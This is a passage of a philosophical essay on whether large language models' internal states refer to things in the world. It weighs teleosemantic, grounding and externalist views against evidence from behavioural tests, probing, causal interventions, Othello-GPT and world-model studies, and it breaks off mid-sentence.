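Formal subjects also offer the best support for Coelho Mollo and Millière's more tentative claim that text prediction can sometimes give a state the right function without any post-training. There are many more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. For example, "seven plus five", "5 + 7" and "five more than seven" all equal twelve. A model could store a continuation for each wording, but computing the sum takes much less storage and also works for new wordings. Training therefore pushes the model to track what the wordings have in common. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example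 of a model trained only to predict moves in a board game (Othello-GPT is the best-known case). Such a model can develop internal states that track the position on the board because this helps it predict the next move.

A board game suits the claim unusually well. A record of legal moves always follows the rules of the game, whereas text about Australia often departs from the facts. The list of moves also determines the position on the board, so the text contains everything the model needs to work it out. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that text prediction would have this effect only in limited domains.

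One might also doubt whether a board position belongs to the world outside the text, since a list of moves can describe a game that nobody played on a board. The position in such a game is abstract, like the number twelve. A state that tracks it could be about something other than words, but that wouldn't show how a state could be about a physical object such as a coconut.

### The same weights without the history

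If content depends on history, two models with the same weights can differ in what their states are about. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, assembles a perfect replica of him. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly imagine an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a finished chatbot. Asked for the capital of Australia, it would answer "Canberra" as reliably as the chatbot. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that its states are still about nothing, because no training has given them functions, and so nothing makes one answer a success and another a failure. Even a little training could begin to change that.

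In a milder version of the story, a model goes through only pretraining but by coincidence ends up with the weights that post-training would have given it. Its states would then be about only the things that pretraining by itself can make them about, perhaps sums and board positions.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether language models could be just as successful without referential grounding. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, the answer has to be yes, since the lucky model performs as well as the trained one. This is in some tension with their later post, in which they expect a good theory of content for neural networks to help predict what will happen when we change an internal state. The state's history can't help with that, because the lucky model would react to every change exactly as the trained model does. A teleosemanticist can reply that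 a replica of a heart would also pump as well as the original. Functions explain why hearts exist, and we don't expect them to add anything to a full physical account of one heartbeat. The reply is reasonable, but it means that the history explains less of a model's behaviour than one might have hoped.

The theory may also attribute content to too many systems. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also tune the internal states of simple controllers to guide successful behaviour. An oven thermostat is one example. If tuning counts as selection, it is hard to see why a chatbot's states would have content but a controller's would not. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that both have content, since they don't think content involves understanding. But many people would say that the controller's reading means something only because engineers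 built it to, and they might say the same about a chatbot.

### Borrowed from the raters

Cojocariu develops this worry into an objection. When a frog's cells misfire, the frog itself goes hungry. A chatbot, by contrast, is trained by raters, and they are the ones in contact with the world. A rater reads a sentence, compares it with what she believes and sends back a number. Cojocariu concludes that the model's history of selection "borrows its world-connection from the raters". In his view, training selects for text that people in contact with the world will accept.

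One objection is that someone else sets the model's standard of success, and another is that the model has no contact with the things it is supposed to track. The first is not enough to show that training can't produce states about the world, because it also applies to a sniffer dog. The dog's trainer hides explosives, which don't matter to the dog, and gives it a treat when it sits down by the right suitcase. The trainer's knowledge therefore determines which of the dog's responses are reinforced. Yet the trained dog has a state that is about explosives, or at least about their smell, whether or not the trainer is there to interpret it.

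However, the dog can smell the explosives, while a text-only model has no such contact with anything it writes about. Cojocariu illustrates the difference with settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. For them, "heavy" shifts in meaning because gravity is weaker, and "outside" comes to suggest a deadly lack of air. The model may go on recommending a step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text the settlers wrote. Events on Mars don't directly change the model's weights in the way that a fly leaving the frog's view stops the cells from firing.

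This shows that the model's information is second-hand and out of date, but such information can still be about its subject. Suppose a settler on Mars has a grandmother on Earth who has never learned that Mars has no breathable air, and she writes to recommend a walk outside. She is wrong about Mars, which is possible only if her advice is about Mars.

Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise appeal to testimony, pointing out that people learn about quarks and ancient cities from books, diagrams and each other. Post-training even resembles a common way of learning geography, in which a schoolgirl learns the world's capitals by having a teacher mark her answers right or wrong. She comes to have a belief about Canberra even though the teacher marks her answers against his own beliefs and neither of them has been to Australia.

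The comparison shows that a belief doesn't need direct contact with the thing it is about, but not that a system with no direct contact with anything could have beliefs or other states with content. The schoolgirl has never seen Canberra, but she has walked around a town and knows what it is like to be in one place and not another. Harnad's dictionary argument requires a base of direct experience like this, and in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* he insists that only a system with a robot's capacity to sense and act on things can have one. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves call models' complete dependence on other people "a substantial difference" from the biological case.

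On their theory, however, this difference doesn't affect whether a model refers. Both their conditions concern the path and history of a particular state, and neither requires the system to have direct contact with something else. Harnad needs a separate reason to require such contact.

Cojocariu argues that teleosemantics earned its credibility with frogs, bees and bacteria, all of which are in direct contact with their surroundings. The theory may have left out contact as a requirement only because nobody had met a case without it. That is a good reason to be cautious about extending the theory to language models, but it doesn't show that the extension is wrong. Teleosemantics also explained why a frog can be mistaken, which contact alone doesn't explain. A stone in the same pond is in contact with the flies that land on it, but it can't be mistaken about them.

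### The sensorigraph and the robot arm

Coelho Mollo and Millière change the story of the octopus to test whether giving a model a camera would make up for its lack of contact with the world. They add a "sensorigraph", a device that sends signals for sights and sounds along the cable alongside the telegraph messages. The octopus intercepts these too, and can learn that a certain pattern of pulses tends to accompany the word "coconut". It can then predict words from sensory signals as well as from other words. But it is still predicting signals from signals, and the new correlation doesn't by itself make either kind of signal about coconuts.

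Sensory signals give the octopus better information about the coconut because they come directly from the coconut rather than from someone's description. But they don't give the octopus's states the function of carrying this information, which the selection condition requires. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore hold that perception isn't sufficient for reference. They also hold that it isn't necessary, because they think a model trained on text alone can meet both conditions.

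Coelho Mollo and Millière consider OpenAI's CLIP a worse candidate for reference than a chatbot that has never processed an image. CLIP learned from pictures and captions to judge which caption belongs to which picture. If a photograph of a wolf came with the caption "my dog", training rewarded CLIP for matching the two. Other developers connect a vision program to an already trained language model without changing the language model's weights. This gives the language model new inputs but does not select any of its states for the information they carry about the things in the pictures.

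Giving a language model a robot body can make equally little difference to the function of its internal states. Google's SayCan used a language model to break requests down into steps for a robot to carry out, but did not train the model on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot had no effect on the function of the model's states.

Perception may still affect what a system's concepts are like. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared how people and models represent about 4,442 words. The models recovered features unrelated to sensing and moving but not those related to them. The study measured how closely the models' concepts resemble human ones, which is different from whether those concepts refer to anything. A person blind from birth can talk about a rainbow, though their concept of one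 presumably differs from a sighted person's.

The case is different when training includes the results of actions. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that in vision-language-action models, such as Gemini Robotics and the π-series, training preserves at least some internal states because they help the system choose actions that achieve a particular result. If a robot misjudges the position of a cup, it will fail to grasp it, regardless of anyone's opinion.

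But much depends on how the training measures success. Developers can train a robot's model to copy the movements a person made when moving a cup by remote control. Training then corrects the model according to how its movements differ from the person's, so the person sets the standard, much as a rater does. The cup affects the training mainly because the person was looking at it and because the developers kept the recordings in which it ended up in the right place. The robot can instead make its own attempts, and training can reinforce the ones that succeed. This is much closer to the frog's case, because the robot is in contact with the cup and the cup's position determines whether the attempt fails.

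Cojocariu would still object that the robot has nothing at stake, whereas a frog that misses too many flies starves. But people learn many things that don't affect their survival. Someone who practises darts gets better at judging the distance to the board, and if she misjudges it, her error is about the board even if she was only playing to pass the time.

Reinforcement of this kind could therefore give a robot states that are about cups regardless of an interpreter or a rater's beliefs. It wouldn't automatically do the same for the model's states about Canberra, which a robot can't handle as it does a cup. Harnad might see the states about cups as a base for the rest, but for Coelho Mollo and Millière, each state needs its own training history.

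### A note about a late flight

Many chatbots can use software tools. Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent whether her flight is on time. The language model writes a query, and the airline's database returns "delayed 40 minutes". The agent saves this in a file, and an hour later the model reads the file and suggests a later train. Which part of the system has a state that is about the flight?

Coelho Mollo and Millière leave the question open, but their two conditions offer some guidance. The database entry has derived intentionality because the airline's staff set up the database to record delays. The model's own states are about the delay only if training selected them for handling such information correctly. If the developers trained the model together with its tools and rewarded it when travellers caught their trains, selection acted on the whole loop of searching, saving and reading.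 The loop may then have a function that none of its parts has alone. But if the developers attached the database to a finished model, as Google did with a robot in SayCan, only the parts have functions.

The saved note is harder to account for, because no training could have selected a note about this particular flight. Millikan illustrated her theory's answer with chameleons. A chameleon on an unfamiliar background might take on a pattern that no chameleon has ever had, so the pattern has no history of selection. But the mechanism that produced it does, and its function is to match the chameleon's skin to its background. The new pattern is therefore supposed to match *this* background, and it can fail to.

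In the same way, if training selected a mechanism for writing notes that agree with the facts, a new note has a standard of accuracy as soon as the model writes it. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly argue that when a model works out a new task from a few examples in its prompt, its states can acquire temporary functions suited to that task without any change to its weights. Cojocariu replies that this process takes place within text even more clearly than the rest of training does.

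Millikan's answer could also explain how "Vessock" referred to the fault in the server logs while the engineer was asleep. Although the name was new, it came from a mechanism that training had already shaped. The explanation depends on what training selected that mechanism for. If training rewarded the model for finding real faults, the name could stand for the fault from the start. But if training rewarded it only for notes that engineers found convincing, the mechanism would have performed its function just as well by naming a fault that didn't exist.

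## Which tests of behaviour could tell the two apart?

A test can separate genuine reference from quasi-intentionality only if the two predict different results. An engineer who reads the model's notes about "Vessock" sees the same words whether the model tracked a real fault or only wrote what engineers find convincing, but she can check the notes against the server logs. If they keep matching faults that nobody had noticed, the second explanation looks unlikely, because sounding convincing wouldn't make them match.

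Let R be the hypothesis that a system has states about a certain thing, Q the hypothesis that it has only quasi-intentionality towards that thing, and E the result of a test. By Bayes's theorem,

P(R | E) / P(Q | E) = [P(E | R) / P(E | Q)] × [P(R) / P(Q)]

The result changes the odds only through the first ratio on the right. Suppose a system that refers would pass 95% of the time and an imitator 90%. A pass then multiplies the odds that the system refers by only about 1.06, but a failure halves them.

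Q is hard to test because it doesn't specify how the imitation works. By definition, the words of a system with quasi-intentionality have the form of reference, so a good enough imitator would pass any test of form. A test can still rule out particular kinds of imitator, such as one that chooses its replies by matching phrases. The engineer's check rules out a system that only writes convincing notes, but it doesn't rule out a mechanism that responds to the fault without being about it, in the way that smoke is caused by fire but isn't about fire.

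### Passing for a person

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing whether a judge in a typed conversation can tell a machine from a person. Ned Block later described a machine that would pass by storing a sensible reply to everything a judge could type in an hour's conversation and looking each reply up. Few people would say it has thoughts about Paris. But nobody could build it, because there are too many possible conversations to store. If an actual machine passes, it therefore can't be Block's, but it could still be a network trained to continue human text.

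In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a Turing test in which participants chatted for five minutes with a person and a program, then said which was the person. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when its instructions gave it a human persona, but only 36% without one. The model's weights were the same in both conditions, so if its "Paris" referred to the city in one, it presumably did in the other. The participants therefore can't have been detecting reference. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) accordingly advises people to specify a system's instructions and tools when describing its abilities, and not to treat a fluent style as evidence of beliefs.

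Harnad doesn't accept passing a conversational test as evidence of grounding either. In *Language writ large* (2025), he grants that a model's output is often indistinguishable from a person's, but holds that the model completely lacks the sensorimotor capacity by which people connect words to things. Since the late 1980s he has defended a stronger, robotic version of Turing's test, in which the candidate must do whatever people can do with the things they talk about, as well as people do it, for a lifetime if necessary. For example, it would have to recognise a coconut, fetch it and open it, in addition to talking about it.

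This test does distinguish between some hypotheses. A system that had learned only patterns among words could not tell the coconut from the gourd beside it, so a robot that keeps fetching the right one must have states that respond to coconuts.

Whether the result bears on reference depends on one's theory of reference. A text-only model can't pass, because it has no camera or arm. Harnad would count that against it, but an externalist would give the failure little weight, since people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to both. A pass is also ambiguous, because a machine like SayCan may fetch a cup without its language model's states gaining any new function. Harnad concedes that a robot could pass and feel nothing, in which case its words would be grounded in his sense but would mean nothing to it.

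### The bear and the sticks

The octopus story is useful because, unlike many arguments about meaning, it predicts particular situations in which the octopus will fail, such as when A needs a weapon against the bear. Bender and Koller describe the octopus's impersonation of B as a weak form of the Turing test, since A has no reason to suspect a trick.

Bender and Koller put the bear emergency to GPT-2 in December 2019, and its first reply was useless. A more elaborate prompt that made the task explicit produced answers they found entertaining but no more helpful. In an appendix, they also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals". They concluded from five attempts that GPT-2 could not do the sum and, they would argue, neither could any pure language model.

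The prediction about arithmetic failed almost at once. In May 2020, a few weeks before Bender and Koller presented their paper, OpenAI reported that GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, had answered every two-digit addition in its test correctly after seeing some worked examples. Today's chatbots also give sensible advice about the bear, telling A to back away slowly, look large and not run. But they test the prediction less directly, because developers have trained them on much more than text prediction.

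These successes rule out one kind of imitator, the kind that only repeats what B said to similar messages. They also show that text carries enough information for useful advice in cases where Bender and Koller expected it not to. But the internet is full of advice about bears, whereas the octopus had only two islanders' messages to learn from.

A tester could try a less familiar situation, such as asking how to keep a leaking canoe afloat with three balloons, a rake and a wet duvet. Presumably no text covers this, so a good answer would require combining facts about each object. But R and Q both predict good advice, because the model's information about duvets could guide the answer equally well whether the state that carries it is about duvets or about what people write about duvets. A bad answer wouldn't settle much either, because someone who has never left the city may give dangerously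 wrong advice about bears and still be talking about bears.

Bender and Koller's general prediction is also hard to refute because it sets no point by which a system must fail. They write that the octopus's use of language will "eventually diverge" from that of a speaker with coherent intents, and that a "sufficiently sensitive" test would expose a system trained only on form. Anyone who holds this view can respond to each success by asking for a more sensitive test. That response is consistent, but it leaves the case against reference resting on their argument about form, with no added support from the tests.

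### How strongly do people smell a flower?

Other researchers look for signs of missing experience in how models rate words. Xu and colleagues compared people's ratings with those of two text-only models, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, and two models also trained on images, GPT-4 and Gemini. The ratings covered six sensory dimensions, five concerning parts of the body, and seven with no direct link to a sense or a movement, such as how pleasant a thing is.

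On pleasantness, GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.93. On how far people experience a thing through actions of the hand and arm, the figure was 0.66. Since people also disagree with each other, Xu and colleagues checked whether a model's ratings differed from a person's more than another person's did. They counted the cases in which they found no evidence of this:

| Kind of dimension | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
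|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

Only GPT-4 had any sensory or motor successes. Its advantage over GPT-3.5 was largest on dimensions that people associate with sight, and the strength of that association accounted for 70% of the variation in the advantage. In the comparison between Gemini and PaLM, it accounted for 26%. This suggests that training on images helped. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the effect of the images.

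The wording of the questions matters more for reference than any of these figures. Xu and colleagues first asked the models how strongly they experienced a word through the senses, but got replies that the models had no body, so they asked how strongly *human beings* experience it. The task was then to predict what people would report. A man born without a sense of smell could do this well or badly for "flower", and he would refer to flowers either way.

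A later experiment confirms that the ratings can improve without new contact with things. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's numerical ratings, with no added pictures, sounds or movements. They then measured how closely the model's arrangement of concepts matched the human one on a separate set of English words. The correlation rose from 0.192 to 0.724, and to 0.577 after training on Dutch ratings alone. Training in a question-and-answer format helped much less. The model had apparently learned how people fill in this kind of questionnaire.

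Before the extra training, GPT-4o-mini did worst on the visual dimension, with a correlation of −0.08, even though it accepts images. Training on pictures evidently doesn't guarantee human-like ratings of how things look. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the earlier study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how deeply language itself encodes sensory experience. If it encodes a great deal, a model without senses could rate words well, and good ratings would be no better evidence that a model has had contact with flowers than bad ratings are that it hasn't.

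Newer models still differ from people in what they associate with abstract words. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a list of 293 abstract nouns such as "justice" and asked for four properties or associations of each. They sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and other inner states, social matters, and verbal association. The models gave more verbal associations than people do and fewer emotions. No model's pattern of answers had a correlation above 0.37 with the human pattern, compared with an estimated 0.97 between groups of people, and larger models were no closer to the human pattern.

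When Chlapanis and colleagues instead had the same models rate 751 nouns on given dimensions, the best model reached about 0.76, against about 0.89 for people, and larger models did do better. The models could evidently judge how strongly a word relates to emotion when asked, but didn't mention emotion as people do when free to list anything.

This is a difference between models and people, and quite possibly one in how they represent justice. It is weak evidence about reference, because people with very different associations can talk about the same thing. A judge asked about "justice" might list statutes, while a child might list being angry at a brother who cheats. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's terms, such ratings and lists are evidence about sensorimotor grounding rather than referential grounding.

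### Defining a rhyme and writing one

Another kind of test compares what a model can explain with what it can do. OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then correctly identified its own words as not rhyming. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls such cases potemkins, after the sham villages in the Potemkin legend.

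Their account begins by explaining why exams work for people. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks each relevant example valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if any human interpretation that agrees with f* on all of S agrees with it everywhere. Exams can be short because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will make that mistake when asked to define a haiku. A model may misunderstand a concept in ways that people don't, so it could agree with f* on S and still be wrong elsewhere.

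To measure this, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even when they had defined a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. The reported failure rate for recognising examples is 0.55 on a scale where 1 is no better than guessing, so the models answered wrongly a little over a quarter of the time.

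In another procedure, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded their own answers. The rate of disagreement was 0.62 on the same scale, where 1 means guessing. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model that wrongly marks its own correct answer must have misunderstood something as a grader. This assumes a wrong mark is never just a slip. The models also rank quite differently on the paper's separate measure of self-contradiction. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03 on that measure and 0.66 on the lower bound, while Claude 3.5 scored 0.61 and 0.36.

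Mancoridis and colleagues didn't measure how often people fail the same tasks, which is a larger gap in the evidence. They give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. That is plausible for the rhymes but less so for every case, since many people can define iambic pentameter and still write a line that doesn't scan. The models are also from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may fail at different rates. In defence of the result, requiring a model to classify several examples correctly, as well as define the concept, improved its later performance only modestly.

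If the rates are accurate, they count against a model's understanding of slant rhyme more than against its reference to slant rhyme. In 1979 Tyler Burge described a patient who tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. Arthritis is a disease of the joints, so the patient misunderstands the concept, but the doctor can correct him only because he is talking about arthritis. Both an imitator that had memorised definitions and a speaker like Burge's patient would show the pattern Mancoridis and colleagues found.

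A failure to draw basic inferences might be more informative. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* considers the idea that to refer with a word, a speaker must draw at least some of the inferences that other speakers draw, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". If a program used "elm" fluently but was as likely to call elms fish as trees, we would have reason to doubt that it was using the English word at all. Current models easily pass such tests, so the tests are useful mainly for ruling out much simpler programs.

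### Two models with the same weights

Ellie Pavlick's *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) considers whether text-only models can serve as models of the human mind, and suggests comparing them with systems that have senses. On this view, if researchers can measure no difference between the two systems' representations, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters. This is sensible when the aim is to explain human behaviour. But if externalism is true, it fails as a test of reference, because two systems with the same representations could still refer to different things, as speakers on Earth and Twin Earth do when they say "water".

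Imagine one company training a model on Earth and another on Twin Earth, before either planet has modern chemistry. Training is a procedure T that turns a text D and some random starting numbers s into weights w:

w = T(D, s)

If people on both planets happen to have written the same strings, and the companies start from the same initial weights, the trained models will have the same weights too. Every possible reply is then equally likely from either model, including replies to questions about what "water" refers to. Externalists hold that if "water" refers at all, it refers to H₂O in the Earth model and to XYZ in the other. Since P(E | H₂O) = P(E | XYZ) for every result E, no questioning can show which planet's model we have.

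For an externalist, behaviour can't show *whether* a word refers to anything, just as it can't show *which* substance the word refers to. Baggio and Murphy's model trained on ant trails could give exactly the same answers as its twin trained on Wikipedia. Testing physical actions instead of language doesn't help with such pairs either, because two identical robots with the same weights will reach for the same cups.

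A Twin Earth case can test whether a model has learned how reference depends on history, but not what the model's own words refer to. Suppose two villages each call the grey pebbles in their river "dorrin", and a laboratory finds that the two rivers' pebbles are different minerals. We then ask the model whether the villagers mean the same mineral. (A made-up word is better than "water" because Putnam's example appears so often in the philosophical literature.) If the model answers no and explains that each village's word refers to the mineral in its own river, it has learned how reference depends on history. But it could have learned this from patterns in human judgements, whatever its own words refer to.

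An internalist can reply that this only shows a flaw in externalism. If what a word means depends only on what happens inside the speaker, then either the twin models mean the same thing by it or neither means anything, and there is no hidden difference for a test to miss. Even then, conversation is no better as a test, because systems that differ inside can also produce the same conversation, as with Block's machine.

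### Can any test in words decide?

Cojocariu argues that no evaluation conducted in language can distinguish genuine grounding from "sufficiently powerful linguistic mastery". Given his view of what training selects for, we should expect acceptable language from models whether or not they are grounded.

The word "sufficiently" makes the claim nearly true by definition, since a system that failed a linguistic test would not have had sufficient mastery. Real models' mastery has limits that linguistic tests can reveal. We learned something about GPT-2 from its answer about the bear, and the engineer's check on the notes about Vessock also involved only text. Cojocariu's conclusion is correct about ideal imitators, but it doesn't follow that every test of a real model is worthless.

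His own notion of grounding also leaves little for a test to discover. He regards grounding as something that organisms achieve by encountering a world that matters to them. On that definition, a chatbot lacks grounding because it isn't an organism, and nothing it says could count for or against that conclusion. People who explain reference by causal history or training have no reason to accept the definition, but they too would need evidence from outside the conversation.

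A common reply is that the same limit applies to other people. We can't inspect a stranger's thoughts any more than a chatbot's, and we go largely by what she says. Turing thought we avoid arguing endlessly about this by adopting the "polite convention" that everyone thinks, and one might extend that convention to machines.

The reply works against anyone who demands proof from a model that they would never ask of a person. But fluent talk is weaker evidence in a model's case, because models learn to talk by imitating people. When a stranger talks fluently about Paris, P(E | Q) is tiny, whereas for a model it may be almost as high as P(E | R). Mancoridis and colleagues make a similar point about exams, which can test people with a few questions only because we already know a lot about how people go wrong.

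What we know about people doesn't come from conversation alone, either. We have bodies like theirs, and we have watched children learn the word "dog" with a dog in the room. A stranger's words are such good evidence partly because of facts like these, and to that extent the comparison with other people supports Cojocariu. It doesn't support the further conclusion that models lack grounding, because a result that is equally likely under both hypotheses doesn't change the odds.

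Suppose a woman learns that a pen friend who wrote to her for ten years about the floods in York was a program. She may well begin to doubt that the letters were about the floods in the way she had assumed. Her doubt comes from what she has learned about the thing that wrote them, since she has found nothing new in the letters themselves.

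## Which tests of internal mechanism could tell the two apart?

The woman whose pen friend turned out to be a program could ask how the program produced its letters. Researchers can study this in a language model in far more detail than in a human brain, because they can read every activation and change any of them while the model runs. Inspecting Block's machine would immediately show that it looks up its replies. It is harder to distinguish a state that is about the floods in York from one that only accompanies talk about them.

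### Reading an activation and changing it

Suppose we want to know whether a model registers that the subject of a sentence is plural. We run it on several thousand sentences, save the vector h that it computes at some layer, and label each sentence "singular" or "plural" ourselves. We then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict our labels from the saved vectors. A linear probe has the form

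p(label | h) = softmax(Wh)

where W is a table of numbers that the probe's training adjusts, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The language model's own weights stay fixed. Finally, we test the probe on new sentences.

If a probe does well, the vectors carry information about number, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such methods, points out that the information can be left over from earlier processing. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed that probes reliably recovered properties such as tense even when those properties could not help a model with its task.

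*Probing Classifiers* (2021) stresses that the score also depends on the choice of probe and test data. A powerful enough probe might compute the answer itself from raw traces of the input. One safeguard is to give each word an arbitrary label and check whether the same kind of probe can learn those labels too. If it can, it is able to memorise, so its success with the real labels means less.

A causal intervention tests whether the model uses the information that a probe finds. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". We change the part of the vector that the probe uses to detect the plural, let the model finish its computation, and see whether "is" becomes more likely. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a milder version, which removes the information and checks whether the model gets worse at its task.

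### Harding's three conditions

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding turned these techniques into a test for representation. She proposed a measurement for each of three conditions that many philosophers of cognitive science accept.

The model's activations h must carry information about the property Z. The amount is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), where H(Z) is our uncertainty about Z and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), so the activations carry at least H(Z) minus that loss.

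The model must **use** the activation's information about Z for its task. To test this, we make the activation less informative about Z and check that the output gets worse in the expected way. For example, if the model gave "is" 99% and "are" 1%, removing the information about grammatical number should bring them closer to 50% each. If "was" replaces "is", the edit has damaged information about tense instead.

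**Misrepresentation.** The activation must be able to get Z wrong. Harding imagines that Google's BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that someone suggests it has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. We could test this by changing the activation so that probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then rates the sentence as more acceptable, that supports the suggestion.

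Both kinds of edit should leave everything else the activation carries unchanged. Researchers can't check every other property, so they train probes for the likely ones and make sure that the probes' outputs barely change. When two properties always occur together, researchers may be unable to change one without the other. Harding accepts that it can then be indeterminate which one the model represents.

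Millière and Buckner describe the three conditions as the mainstream view, but *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third, the capacity for misrepresentation. Harding includes it to explain a system's failures, as representation explains its successes. The 2025 paper replies that neither explains anything by itself, so a test for representation need not include the capacity for error. That may be right about explanation, but a state that could not be wrong would have the fire-or-fog problem, and we would have no reason to say that it is about fire. The third condition therefore seems to matter most for aboutness. Measuring it also requires the most assumptions, since the experimenter has to supply both the correct label and the standard for judging whether the output improves.

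### A model trained on lists of moves

The best-known application of these methods is to a small model trained on Othello moves instead of sentences. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a player who encloses a line of the opponent's discs flips them to their own colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the kind of network used for language on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of tokens such as "E6", drawn from a vocabulary with one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. The data did not describe the board, the colours or the rules, and the 60 tokens began as random vectors, so the network started with no information that C4 is next to B4.

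The trained network, Othello-GPT, almost always predicted a legal move. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves. This copy still predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time on the original test games.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes had error rates above 20%, but slightly more complex ones were very accurate. To intervene, they took a game in progress and altered the model's activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different disc. They repeated the edit at each later layer because those layers also draw on unedited information about the board, so changing a single layer was unlikely to be enough. They then counted the model's errors for the altered board, both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed.

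| Measure | Trained model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal top prediction | 0.01% | 93.29% before training |
| Error of the more complex probe | 1.7% | about 26% on an untrained network |
| Wrong moves per case, after editing to a reachable board | 0.12 | 2.68 without the edit |
| Wrong moves per case, after editing to an unreachable board | 0.06 | 2.59 without the edit |

No sequence of legal moves leads to the boards in the last row, so they could not have been in the training data. The model's predictions for those boards still followed the rules.

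Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the linear probes had failed. The network does not encode black and white in a simple way. It encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy. Editing became simpler too, since adding a multiple of one vector was enough to flip a disc:

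x′ = x + αd

Here x is the activation, d is a direction such as the one for "mine", and α sets how far the edit moves x along d. The edit left 0.10 wrong moves per case, compared with 2.72 without it.

This also helps with Goldstein and Levinstein's worry that a powerful probe might recover the list of moves from the activations and compute the board itself, even if the model never does. A linear probe can compute very little, and a board that existed only in the probe would hardly explain why the edits changed the model's moves as the rules of Othello require.

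But the model doesn't rely only on its internal board to choose moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, nearly every empty square may be a legal move, so a shortcut could suffice. A group including Adam Karvonen argued in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) that much of the network's computation consists of narrow rules, each covering a small pattern of squares. This makes "world model" sound too grand for the mechanism, but it doesn't show that the board is missing, since edits to it still worked late in the game.

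The result also extends to other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, each predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time, but the error rate rose to about 3–6% when they had to produce two moves in a row. Yuan and Søgaard also report up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", and take this as a counterexample to Harnad's and Bender and Koller's claims. Their method learns to map one model's activations to another's without matched examples. A close match shows that two networks trained on the same transcripts have organised them similarly. The match doesn't connect either network to a board, for much the same reason that two copies of Harnad's dictionary can't ground each other.

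Othello-GPT clearly meets Harding's first two conditions. The edits provide less direct evidence about the third, because they changed a correct internal board state to an incorrect one. Harding's test would start with a game in which the model predicts an illegal move without any edit, then check whether correcting the board state also corrects the prediction.

### Good directions from a bad map

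Keyon Vafa, Justin Chen and colleagues tested whether accurate prediction requires an accurate internal model of the domain, as Othello-GPT might suggest. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), they trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Nearly every turn the networks proposed was legal, and a probe on a network trained on shortest routes could identify the taxi's current intersection about 91% of the time.

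The researchers then applied a stricter test. If two routes bring a taxi to the same intersection and the destination is the same, the taxi can continue in exactly the same ways. The shortest-route network allowed the same continuations in only about a tenth of the cases they tested. The street map implied by its outputs contained streets that don't exist and flyovers over other roads. Because of these flaws, forcing the network to take a detour at 1% of turns cut the share of journeys it completed legally from nearly all to roughly two-thirds.

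A network trained on random routes handled detours much better than one trained on shortest routes. Shortest routes seldom lead anywhere unexpected, so training on them does little to teach a network how the rest of the streets connect. The same group found a similar contrast in Othello, where training on random games produced a coherent model but training on championship games did not.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Peter Chang and colleagues moved from streets to planets. They trained a network on the orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.9% of the variation in where planets went next. Newton's law,

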